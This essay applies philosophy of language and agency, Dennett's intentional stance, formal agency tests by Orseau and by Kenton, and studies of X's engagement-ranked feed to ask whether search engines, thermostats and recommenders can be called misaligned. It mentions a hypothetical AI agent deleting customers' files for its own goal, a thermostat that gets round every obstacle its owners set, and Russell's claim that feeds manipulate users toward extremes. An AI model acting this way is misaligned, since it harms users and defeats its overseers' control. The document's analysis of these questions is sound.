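The group might also have been talking about the company. People often use a product's name for the firm behind it, just as a waiter who says "the ham sandwich left without paying" means the customer who ordered it. A firm can take sides, so on this reading the complaint needs no special account of "aligned".

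These tests can show what speakers assume, but not whether the assumption is true. "The priest is pregnant" sounds like a category mistake only to people who assume that all priests are men. In a laboratory where everyone thinks of software as pursuing goals, "the search engine is disloyal" may sound normal, but thinking of the engine this way doesn't give it goals.

### What a technical definition can add

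A profession can restrict a word to a certain class of things. Martin gives the example of "deductible", which is true of some expenses and false of others but doesn't apply to anything else, so a cat is neither deductible nor non-deductible. AI researchers could likewise decide that "aligned" and "misaligned" apply only to systems with goals.

The published definitions mostly don't include such a rule. Read literally, Christiano's definition makes "trying" a condition that the search engine fails, so "aligned" is false of it and "not aligned" is true. But a literal reading may not be enough, because speakers can take some of a definition's conditions for granted. A dictionary might define a bachelor as an unmarried adult man, yet "Julius is not a bachelor" suggests that he is a married man, rather than a woman or a boy. Alignment researchers may have come to treat "trying" the same way,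 since they mostly discuss systems that they already regard as pursuing something. In that case, the presupposition comes from how researchers usually use the word and doesn't appear in their definitions.

The formula that compares the human's utility function with the AI's is a slightly different case. If a system has no utility function, the phrase "the AI's utility function" describes nothing, like "the present King of France". Strawson would say that the question of whether the system is aligned doesn't arise. Russell would say that it is false that the system is aligned.

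Whichever of these is right, a rule about a technical term can't show that the consumer group made a mistake, because the group used an ordinary word in its ordinary sense. A researcher who calls the complaint a category error is responding to a claim the group didn't make.

Even if the group did presuppose that the engine has goals, its complaint might survive. Strawson himself noticed that a false presupposition doesn't always stop people from judging what someone said. In an example of his that Yablo discusses, a seller tells a buyer, "The lodger next door has offered me twice that sum," when there is no lodger. The buyer can fairly answer, "That's false," and the seller's defense would be lame if he said that without a lodger the question of truth doesn't arise. The search company would offer much the same defense if it answered the complaint by pointing out that its engine has no goals.

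Yablo argues that speakers vouch for what they assert, but not in general for what they presuppose. The consumer group vouched for the claim that the results serve advertisers at the users' expense, which anyone can check by searching for a plumber. If the group had also warned that the engine will resist any change to its formula, that warning would have depended on the engine having goals to protect, and without such goals it would have lost its support. Yablo calls this kind of failure "disruptive" because the false presupposition was part of the speaker's evidence, but the speaker has still made a claim that people can judge.

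### Is the "neither" verdict itself true?

Suppose someone uses "aligned" and "misaligned" only in a technical sense that presupposes goals, and agrees with Strawson that a sentence whose presupposition fails is neither true nor false. For this person, "the search engine is aligned" and "the search engine is misaligned" both lack a truth value, because a search engine has no goals. The "neither" verdict is that the engine is not aligned and not misaligned. Whether that is true depends on how "not" and "and" work when their parts have no truth value.

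The logician Stephen Kleene proposed two sets of rules, one weak and one strong. The Open Logic Project's *Kleene logics* explains them by treating a truth value as the result of a computation that might never finish. To negate a sentence, we compute its value and reverse it, so if the computation never finishes, the negation has no value either. For "and", the weak rules have us compute one part and then the other, so the whole has no value if either computation never finishes. Martin compares the missing value under the weak rules to an infection that spreads from any part to the whole. The strong rules have us run both computations at once and stop if either returns "false", since an "and" sentence with a false part is false whatever the value of the other part.

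In the table, the last column keeps the weak rules but gives "not" a different meaning.

| Sentence about the search engine | Weak Kleene | Strong Kleene | Weak Kleene with Bochvar's "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is aligned | no value | no value | no value |
| It is misaligned | no value | no value | no value |
| It is not aligned | no value | no value | true |
| It is not misaligned | no value | no value | true |
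| It is not aligned and not misaligned | no value | no value | **true** |
| It is aligned and Lisbon is the capital of France | no value | false | no value |

The row about Lisbon shows how the weak and strong rules differ. The "neither" verdict lacks a truth value under both sets of rules, because neither of its parts is false. Someone who gives this verdict because they think the words "aligned" and "misaligned" are out of place here still has to use both words, so the verdict is faulty for the same reason.

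Richmond Thomason developed a more forgiving method for category mistakes. It fills each gap with "true" or "false" in every possible way, and counts a sentence as true if it comes out true every time. "The engine is either aligned or not aligned" therefore counts as true, which is the result most people want. But the "neither" verdict comes out true only when both gaps are filled with "false", so it still has no truth value.

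The weak rules have worse results for general statements. Suppose a company runs a search engine and an AI agent, and the agent has been deleting customers' files to reach a goal of its own. "At least one of our systems is misaligned" looks plainly true. Under the weak rules it has no truth value, because the search engine is one of the systems and "misaligned" doesn't apply to it. Under the strong rules it is true, because one true case is enough.

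A more practical problem is that people may disagree about which systems "All our systems are aligned" covers. The philosopher James Shaw noticed that people take "Bob uprooted everything in his yard and burned it" to be about the trees and ignore a pile of planks, because nobody can uproot a plank. He suggested that listeners leave out the things that would deprive the sentence of a truth value. If so, people who think that only agents can be aligned will leave the search engine out of the company's assurance, while others will think it is included. But listeners don't always leave such things out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Mankowitz, in which Xerxes puts away the tangled cables on his desk and leaves the books and papers. "Xerxes untangled and put away everything on his desk" sounds false, even though nobody can untangle a book. The company would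 do better to name the systems it has checked.

### Bochvar's repair and its costs

In 1938 the Russian logician Dmitry Bochvar added a second kind of "not" to a logic with the weak rules. As Carrara and Pra Baldi explain in *The External Version of a Subclassical Logic*, he introduced operators that always give a yes-or-no answer about a sentence, even if the sentence has no ordinary truth value. The second "not", called external negation, means roughly "it is not true that". It gives "true" when applied to a false sentence or to one with no value. So "It is not true that the search engine is aligned, and it is not true that it is misaligned" is true, as the last column of the table shows.

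One problem is that English speakers use the same word for both kinds of negation. "The tarts were not stolen by the knave: there is no knave" seems to need the external kind, since the ordinary kind would take the knave for granted. Some theorists conclude that "not" is ambiguous. That is controversial, partly because nobody had found a language with a separate word for each kind, according to the original text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011). So if a researcher says "the search engine is not aligned" and means only that the question doesn't arise, readers will probably hear a criticism.

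External negation also removes the distinction that the verdict was supposed to draw. As far as its goal is concerned, the agent that likes its log files in alphabetical order is neither aligned nor misaligned, and both claims about it are false. The external negations of both claims are therefore true. This makes the repaired sentence true of the agent as well as the search engine, although the agent has goals and the engine has none. Another of Bochvar's operators, which the Open Logic Project calls "is undefined", separates them. It gives "true" only for a sentence with no value, so "it is undefined whether the system is aligned" is true of the engine and false of the agent. In plain English, it means that the question of alignment doesn't arise.

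The repair also requires us to use the word "true" differently. Ordinarily, the statement that the engine is aligned is true if and only if the engine is aligned, and false if and only if it is not aligned. Timothy Williamson used these two principles to argue against truth-value gaps. Suppose the statement is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, the engine is not aligned. But since it isn't false, it is not the case that the engine is not aligned, which contradicts the first conclusion.

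Someone who distinguishes two kinds of negation can reply that "not" changes its meaning during the argument. But then "it is true that the engine is aligned" is false while "the engine is aligned" has no truth value, so we can no longer treat the two sentences as interchangeable. Some philosophers think that paradoxes such as "this sentence is false" force us to give up Williamson's principles anyway, but search engines alone seem too weak a reason to do so.

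### Three meanings of "neither"

A person who says that the search engine is neither aligned nor misaligned may mean that there is a truth-value gap. Seuren (1990), in a theory of presupposition with gaps, stresses that a sentence in a gap has no truth value at all, rather than a third one. On this reading, the engine would not count as half aligned, and changing its formula would not make it more aligned unless the change turned it into a system with goals.

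Other people mean that the engine has a middle value. If it gives excellent results for medical questions but poor ones for plumbers, for example, they would call it partly aligned. Martin notes that logicians have read the third value as "indeterminate" or "unknown" as well as "meaningless", so appealing to three-valued logic doesn't settle which one a speaker means. A middle value may suit borderline cases, but it implies that a better formula could make the engine aligned, which the category-error argument denies. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that the engine is partly aligned from the premise that it has no goals.

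A plain double denial makes the fewest assumptions. Following Russell, the speaker says it is false that the engine has goals that agree with its users' wishes, and false that it has goals that conflict with them. Both denials are true if the engine has no goals, and neither requires a gap or a second kind of "not". The double denial would also be true of the agent with the alphabetical log files, so the speaker has to add that it holds here because the engine has no goals. With that reason, the "neither" verdict is coherent and, on a motivational definition, true of this search engine, even though the woman with the burst pipe still has to scroll past six advertisers.

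## A thermostat and the test of whether agent talk predicts anything

The "neither" verdict on the search engine depended on the assumption that a program applying a fixed formula pursues no goals. Anyone who doubts that assumption needs a way to check it. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and philosophers have argued about it using the household thermostat. They agree on how such a simple device works but disagree about whether it makes sense to say it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees.

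### Three beliefs and a goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) described a thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any opinion about the weather, the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat was on. He also saw no need to say that it understood the concept of "too cold", since those words belong to our language.

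McCarthy called ascribing beliefs to a machine legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs to a simple thermostat was legitimate but unnecessary, and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke people. He still saw a modest benefit, because the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. He didn't think complexity mattered much, since cars are more complex than thermostats and he found it hard to ascribe beliefs to them. He ascribed none to stones, because he preferred the most economical ascription that explains a thing's behavior.

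He also applied this way of talking to his own heating. When the upstairs of his house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. A valve had stuck, so a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but couldn't. Talk of beliefs gave him a sensible list of possible causes, but saying "the sensor may be reading low" would have done the same.

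In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs. He asked readers to think hard for a minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He said he was asserting this rather than arguing for it. He explained that we find it natural to describe tools, metaphorically, as if they had purposes of their own because they are extensions of our purposes.

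McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows. A parent might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The child can then correctly predict that the furnace will turn off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody would need a number system just to deal with nothing or with one thing.

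Searle and McCarthy were partly addressing different questions. Searle asked whether a thermostat has beliefs in the sense that people do, and McCarthy asked when it is useful to say that it does. McCarthy's question matters more for alignment verdicts, because people who call a system misaligned are usually warning others about what it will do.

### Three ways to predict a thermostat

Daniel Dennett had already built a theory around prediction. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three "stances" someone might take towards a chess computer, and all three also work on a thermostat.

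- **The physical stance** uses the laws of physics and the material a thing consists of. A metal strip bends as it warms and breaks an electrical contact, so the boiler goes off.
- **The design stance** ignores the materials and assumes that the thing works as designed. The dial is at 20, so the boiler will go off when the room is slightly warmer than that.
- **The intentional stance** treats the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. The thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 17, so it will turn the boiler on.

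Dennett would take the intentional stance to play against the chess computer, the design stance to redesign it, and the physical stance to repair it, since only the physical stance lets us predict a breakdown. By 1971 the best chess computers were too complicated for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it, whereas we can predict a thermostat from its design.

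In 1971 Dennett said only that we can predict some systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that it makes no difference to the predictions whether we call these real beliefs or "Intentional whatnots". *True Believers* (Dennett 1981) makes the bolder claim that a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of its behavior, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being predictable in this way.

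Dennett counted the thermostat as the most degenerate case worth discussing. Its beliefs are hardly about heat, because the same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. With more senses and more ways to act, it would fit fewer other jobs, and it would become more natural to say that its beliefs were about the particular room it was in. He saw "no magic moment" at which a thermostat turns into something that really represents the world.

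Dennett's idea suggests a test for alignment verdicts under a motivational definition. We should call a system aligned or misaligned only if treating it as an agent predicts its behavior better than the other stances do. This is stricter than Dennett's own standard, which counts the thermostat as a minimal case. The thermostat fails the stricter test because "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches at about 20 degrees" lead to the same predictions.

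### Three faults

Comparing some ordinary faults shows what the test rules out. Suppose that some tenants want their flat at 20 degrees.

In one flat, the landlord has left the thermostat at 25 degrees, which is warmer than the tenants want. The word "misaligned" is most apt in a case like this, because the goal we would ascribe to the thermostat conflicts with what the tenants want. But "badly set" describes the same problem and also makes the fix clear, which is to turn the dial. "Misaligned" could only add the prediction that the thermostat will keep heating the flat to 25 degrees after the tenants turn the dial down, and that prediction is false.

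In another flat, the dial is at 20 but the sensor reads five degrees low, so the room again settles at about 25. For cases like this, McCarthy suggested a slightly richer description in which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature should be and another about what it is. On that description, the thermostat has the right goal and a false belief. By Christiano's definition it is aligned, like the assistant who bought apples for an employer who preferred oranges. It would also be wrong to call the thermostat "badly set", because the dial is set correctly.

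The tenants could not tell these faults apart by watching the boiler. A thermostat that "wants" 25 degrees and has a good sensor turns the boiler on and off at the same temperatures as one that "wants" 20 and has a sensor that reads five degrees low. The tenants would have to look at the dial or hold up another thermometer. They would then know which part was at fault and would no longer need to discuss the thermostat's goals.

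In a third flat, an electrician has connected the bedroom thermostat to the kitchen heater. The bedroom stays at 16 degrees, so the thermostat keeps the heater on, and the kitchen rises above 30. An agent that wanted a warm bedroom might notice that the heater wasn't warming it and try something else. The intentional stance therefore predicts the wrong behavior, unless we also attribute to the thermostat a persistent false belief that the heat is reaching the bedroom. The design stance correctly predicts that the switch will stay on as long as the sensor is cold. Calling this thermostat misaligned would lead the tenants to check its "goal", which is fine, when the fault is in the wiring.

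### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of description. A description of a system as a device states which outputs it gives for which inputs. A description of it as an agent states what it is trying to achieve. An observer watches the system and asks how probable its behavior would have been under each kind of description. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

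probability that it is an agent = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability of the observed behavior if the system is an agent, and *D* is its probability if the system is a device.

*D* averages over many possible devices, and *A* averages over many possible goals and, for each goal, many possible rates of error. This averaging prevents either side from scoring higher just by being flexible. A family of devices that could produce any behavior must spread its probability over many behaviors, so it assigns little to the one that occurred. In the most general version, a device whose description takes *n* bits has a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight.

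Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible devices responded only to what was directly in front of the triangle and to its previous move. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons, but sometimes made mistakes. The paper's log-likelihoods convert to the following odds.

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds in its favor |
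|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | More than 30 million to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |

An agent does not have to be efficient to be recognizable. The detour to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and a simple device was unlikely to get there. The triangle that followed the walls is more debatable. As Orseau and colleagues point out, the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains its path without any intentions, so there is no need to suppose that it wanted to avoid walls. "Avoid walls" was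 also not on their list of goals, which contained only balloons.

Following Dennett, they described a thermostat as on a "knife edge", though they did not put one on the grid. It is on a knife edge because the device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". They contrasted it with the part of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that chooses good moves without looking ahead. To describe that part as a device, we would have to list an enormous number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is short.

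### Ten new routes

Equal starting odds are generous to thermostats. Most machines in a house are not agents, so a cautious observer might start at 100 to 1 in favor of "device". Bayes' rule then says that

new odds for "agent" = old odds for "agent" × (*A* / *D*).

If both descriptions predict a thermostat's behavior equally well, *A* / *D* is 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1 for "device", however long the observer watches.

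Now take the sort of improved thermostat that Dennett imagined. It can see people shivering, choose the boiler's fuel, order it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Suppose that the owner keeps blocking whatever it last used to warm the room, and that it gets the room to 20 degrees anyway by a new route. It orders a different fuel, then opens the blinds on the sunny side, then sends someone a message asking them to shut a window. It does this ten times, and each new route is twice as likely if the system is an agent as it is if the system is a device. The evidence multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, which is 1,024:

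1/100 × 1,024 = 10.24.

The odds are now about 10 to 1 for "agent", a probability of about 91 percent. This is the observer's confidence that the system is an agent, not the degree to which it is one. The odds would already have been just past even after the seventh route.

We can multiply the ratios only if each route is separate evidence. If the owner learns that a programmer wrote all ten routes into a list of fallbacks, "it works down this list" predicts them as well as any goal does. The ratio for each route falls to about 1, and the odds return to roughly 100 to 1 for "device". To tell the two descriptions apart, the owner would need an obstacle that the programmer hadn't thought of.

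If the odds do favor "agent", the word "misaligned" starts to mean more than "badly set". Suppose the improved thermostat keeps finding ways to heat the room to 25 degrees when the tenants want 20. If they close the radiator valve, they should expect it to look for heat elsewhere. They would have no reason to expect that from an ordinary thermostat with its dial at 25.

### Changing what the switch does

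*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that the calculation uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as something that was trying to stop it, so the method could mistake the rock for an agent. The paper also points out that if a system has very few possible behaviors, such as a single choice between two options, any description of what it does is already short, so describing it by a goal saves nothing.

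They proposed a different test. A system is an agent if it would change its policy (its rule for choosing what to do) if its actions had different effects. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but the floor is icy, so it gets where it was heading with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

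0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. It therefore heads right. Suppose that an experimenter now puts the cheese on the right only a tenth of the time, and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts heading left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice made it slide the wrong way three times out of four.

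Further experiments show what the mouse's goal is. If the experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. So it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. If the experimenter instead stops the mouse's choice of direction from affecting anything, the mouse stops adjusting to the cheese as well, which shows that it had been adjusting because of the effects its choices would have. Kenton and colleagues proved that a procedure made up of such experiments correctly identifies the agents, their decisions and their goals. They assumed, among other things, that agents always choose the best action available.

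On this definition, an ordinary thermostat is not an agent. If someone modifies the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat connected to the kitchen heater failed in the same way, because it kept operating as before after the electrician changed what its switch did.

But if the designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The trained policy is frozen and generally would not adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

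Kenton and colleagues' definition gives a different result for AlphaGo than Orseau and colleagues' method. The method strongly favors calling the part that chooses moves an agent. But if someone changed the rules of Go so that the player with less territory won, that part would keep playing for more territory until somebody retrained it, so it is not an agent under the definition without its training.

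Including the creation process also affects who or what is misaligned. Suppose a landlord who profits from selling heat orders thermostats that cannot go below 23 degrees. The landlord would have ordered different ones if cold flats had been more profitable, so the landlord's goal conflicts with the tenants' wishes. Calling the thermostat misaligned would direct their complaint at the wrong target. It is harder to shift the verdict from a trained system to the process that created it. As Christiano warned, training can produce a system that pursues something other than what the training rewarded, so we could not infer what the finished system does from what the training process was adapting towards.

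### Does it depend on who is asking?

An engineer who knows exactly how a thermostat works doesn't need to talk about its beliefs, but the child with the candle may find such talk helpful. If the test is whether agent talk improves somebody's predictions, the same thermostat might pass it for the child and fail it for the engineer. Searle thought that the distinction between mental and nonmental things could not be "in the eye of the beholder", because then anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental.

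Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer. They call their result a subjective probability that accounts for the observer's background knowledge and biases. Dennett held in 1981 that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would work is perfectly objective.

He defended this with a thought experiment taken from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from the physics of our particles, so that we were to them as thermostats are to engineers. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view? Dennett imagined a Martian and a human overhearing Mrs. Gardner on the telephone. Her husband is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction,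 but must first calculate many physical details, including how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid a collision. Dennett concluded that a Martian who did not also see the Gardners as having beliefs and desires would be missing a real pattern, and the human's success would look like magic to it.

Searle accepted that we would ascribe mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would stop once we could explain its behavior without them, especially if we knew it was running a formal program. Dennett would still ascribe them if doing so captured a pattern in the robot's behavior.

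Dennett's answer suggests a better form of the test for alignment verdicts. We can ask how much anyone would have to know to make equally good predictions without agent talk, instead of whether a particular observer needs it. Both the engineer and the child need the setting and the temperature to predict a thermostat, so talking about its goals doesn't reduce what they need to know. To predict the Gardners without mentioning what they want, any observer would need to know far more, including the position of every car on the road.

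The result still depends partly on the observer, who has to choose which descriptions to compare. Orseau and colleagues' triangle once headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The odds were hundreds of trillions to 1 for "agent" if the calculation allowed agents to change their goals, but about a trillion to 1 for "device" if it did not. The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who began at 10,000 to 1 for "device" would still favor "device" by about 10 to 1 after the improved thermostat's ten new routes, though four more routes would make "agent" more likely. People who disagree about whether a system is an agent should therefore state their starting odds and the descriptions they compared, since these may explain the disagreement.

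Kenton and colleagues' test depends less on the observer's expectations, because it concerns what the system would do if its circumstances changed. But the observer still has to decide whether to count the designers as part of the system. The system also has to be able to find out about the change. Even a person will keep switching on a heater that now cools the room if nobody tells her and she can't feel the difference.

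### Is the test too generous?

Dennett himself raised the opposite worry, that this test would make anything an agent. He could describe the lectern in front of him as a rational agent that believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted only to stay there, and he would correctly predict that it would stay put. He answered that the intentional stance added no predictive power here, because everybody already knew what the lectern was going to do and he had invented its beliefs and desires to fit.

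Lightning is a slightly harder case. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, and thinking this way helped the electrician protect a water pump. He could have said the same thing in terms of electrical resistance, so a comparison with the physical stance excludes lightning too. Because the comparison excludes lecterns, lightning and thermostats, it also answers Searle's complaint that if thermostats have beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", at least for alignment verdicts. Chatbots are harder to exclude, because their makers cannot predict their behaviour in detail from their design.

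A system can pass the test while being nothing like a mind in Searle's sense. The improved thermostat, for example, could pass without ever having a nervous or superstitious belief. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which an agent must model the world, compare the consequences of possible actions and choose the one that best advances its goals. The paper sets aside the "broad and metaphorical" sense in which a thermostat might be agent-like.

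By that standard, watching the improved thermostat get around ten obstacles would not show that it was an agent. It might compare possible outcomes in advance, or it might look up each response in a vast table acquired in training. If it used a table, it would be neither aligned nor misaligned, even if it kept the flat at 25 degrees against the tenants' wishes and got around everything they tried. The tenants would have little reason to care about the difference until they found an obstacle unlike any in the table. Such an obstacle might stop a system that looks up its responses but not one that can work out a new plan.

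## A social media feed ranked by engagement

Billions of people use recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each user. Most social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching. AI researchers often cite these feeds as existing examples of misaligned AI, even though the ranking program may plan no further ahead than a household thermostat.

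### From predictions to a ranking

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, published much of its recommendation code that March. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explains the core of it. For each user and post, a trained model estimates the probability of several responses. There were ten of these in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, including a reply, a retweet and a stay of at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly also predicted how long someone would watch a video. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

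score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ might be the probability of a like and *w*₁ the weight of a like. Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

The weights matter a great deal. In an early published version, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter’s open source algorithm*. Suppose that a user has a 30 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. She has a 4 percent chance of liking a political jibe and a 5 percent chance of replying to it, probably to object. Counting only likes and replies, the scores are

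photo: 0.5 × 0.30 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.42

jibe: 0.5 × 0.04 + 27 × 0.05 = 1.37.

The jibe comes first, although she is more than seven times as likely to like the photo. If the company cut the weight of a reply to 1, the photo would score 0.16 and the jibe 0.07, so the photo would come first. The model's predictions about her would not change.

Twitter stored its weights separately from the code because staff adjusted them often. In August 2026 X published its current weights along with the ranking code, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. In those weights, copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as liking it, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Some weights are negative, so a post loses points if the model expects the user to mark it "not interested". *X AI Algorithm Update*, by Mick, an X user who reads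 each release of the code, reports that this weight went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, enough to cancel out almost 79 likes. A transformer based on Grok, the company's language model, now makes the predictions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

Companies rank by engagement because they earn money from advertising and want people to stay. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that a general goal such as keeping users entertained doesn't help decide which post to show someone next, whereas predicted clicks and replies do. The ranker therefore uses a formula that stands in for the company's goal. It can apply the formula without representing what the user will be like next month or comparing one future with another.

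### Two claims about misaligned feeds

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can do better than showing people what they already like. It can change people so that their clicks become easier to predict. He thought that people with extreme political views are more predictable, and that the algorithm therefore learns to push users towards extremes. He compared it to any rational entity that learns to change its environment to get more reward, with the user's mind as the environment.

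Jonathan Stray and four co-authors made a more modest claim in *What Are You Optimizing For?* (2021). They collected cases in which companies changed their recommenders to serve values such as diversity, well-being and factual accuracy. Typically, people labeled examples of good or bad content, and engineers trained a classifier on the labels and added its output to the ranking. This often worked, but companies dealt with one problem at a time and seldom involved users. Stray and his co-authors borrowed ideas from alignment research to help recommenders learn more directly what people value. A behavioral definition of alignment is enough for this purpose, so they did not need to suppose that a recommender is trying to do anything.

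The modest claim requires evidence that a feed promotes something other than what people value. Stuart Russell's claim also requires evidence that the feed changes people, and that it does so *because* the change brings in more clicks.

### What the feed promotes

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than the chronological ones. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17).

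Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the political ones lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-ranked feed. So the ranking that kept people on the site longer also showed them political tweets that they said they wanted less.

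The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the roughly twenty tweets they had collected, starting with the ones the user said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and partisan content, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed that matched people's stated preferences might therefore be more pleasant without being any fairer to their opponents, though with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

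A feed can also be compared with people's basic values instead of their opinions of single tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared how 715 American X users ranked 19 values, such as tradition and caring, with how often posts expressed them. They used a correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed and −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted among those posts. For the promoted values, the correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though in a second study it was slightly above zero for Republicans.

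Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain this. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their own values, but Democrats on average replied to posts that did not. If the ranker weights predicted replies heavily, each angry reply could lead it to show the user more posts that anger them. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on individual behavior included only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

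Epstein and colleagues call the feed "misaligned", and their measure doesn't require the ranker to have goals. But a correlation of −0.15 is weak, and it fits a feed whose ranking has little to do with people's values better than one that works against those values. If "misaligned" means that the feed conflicts with its target, rather than just failing to match it, the evidence of misalignment is stronger for Democrats than for users in general.

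### What the feed does to people

Researchers can test whether a feed changes people by randomly assigning them different feeds. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). They moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down for some users and added more of them for others. Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same method to test five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Some of these rankings moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one added news from a politically varied set of sources. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one (*The political effects of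 X’s feed algorithm*, 2026).

The first two studies measured feelings about political parties on a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Experiment | Participants and length | Feelings about the parties | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, ten days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more | No significant change |
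| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 people, six months | Gap between own and other party 1.5 degrees smaller | Per day, 0.37 minutes less on Facebook, 0.2 less on Reddit, 0.32 more on X |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 people, seven weeks | No significant change in polarization | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations after switching to the algorithm |

Piccardi and colleagues showed that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their political opponents within about a week. They did not show that ranking by engagement pushes hostile posts to the top. In their data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones.

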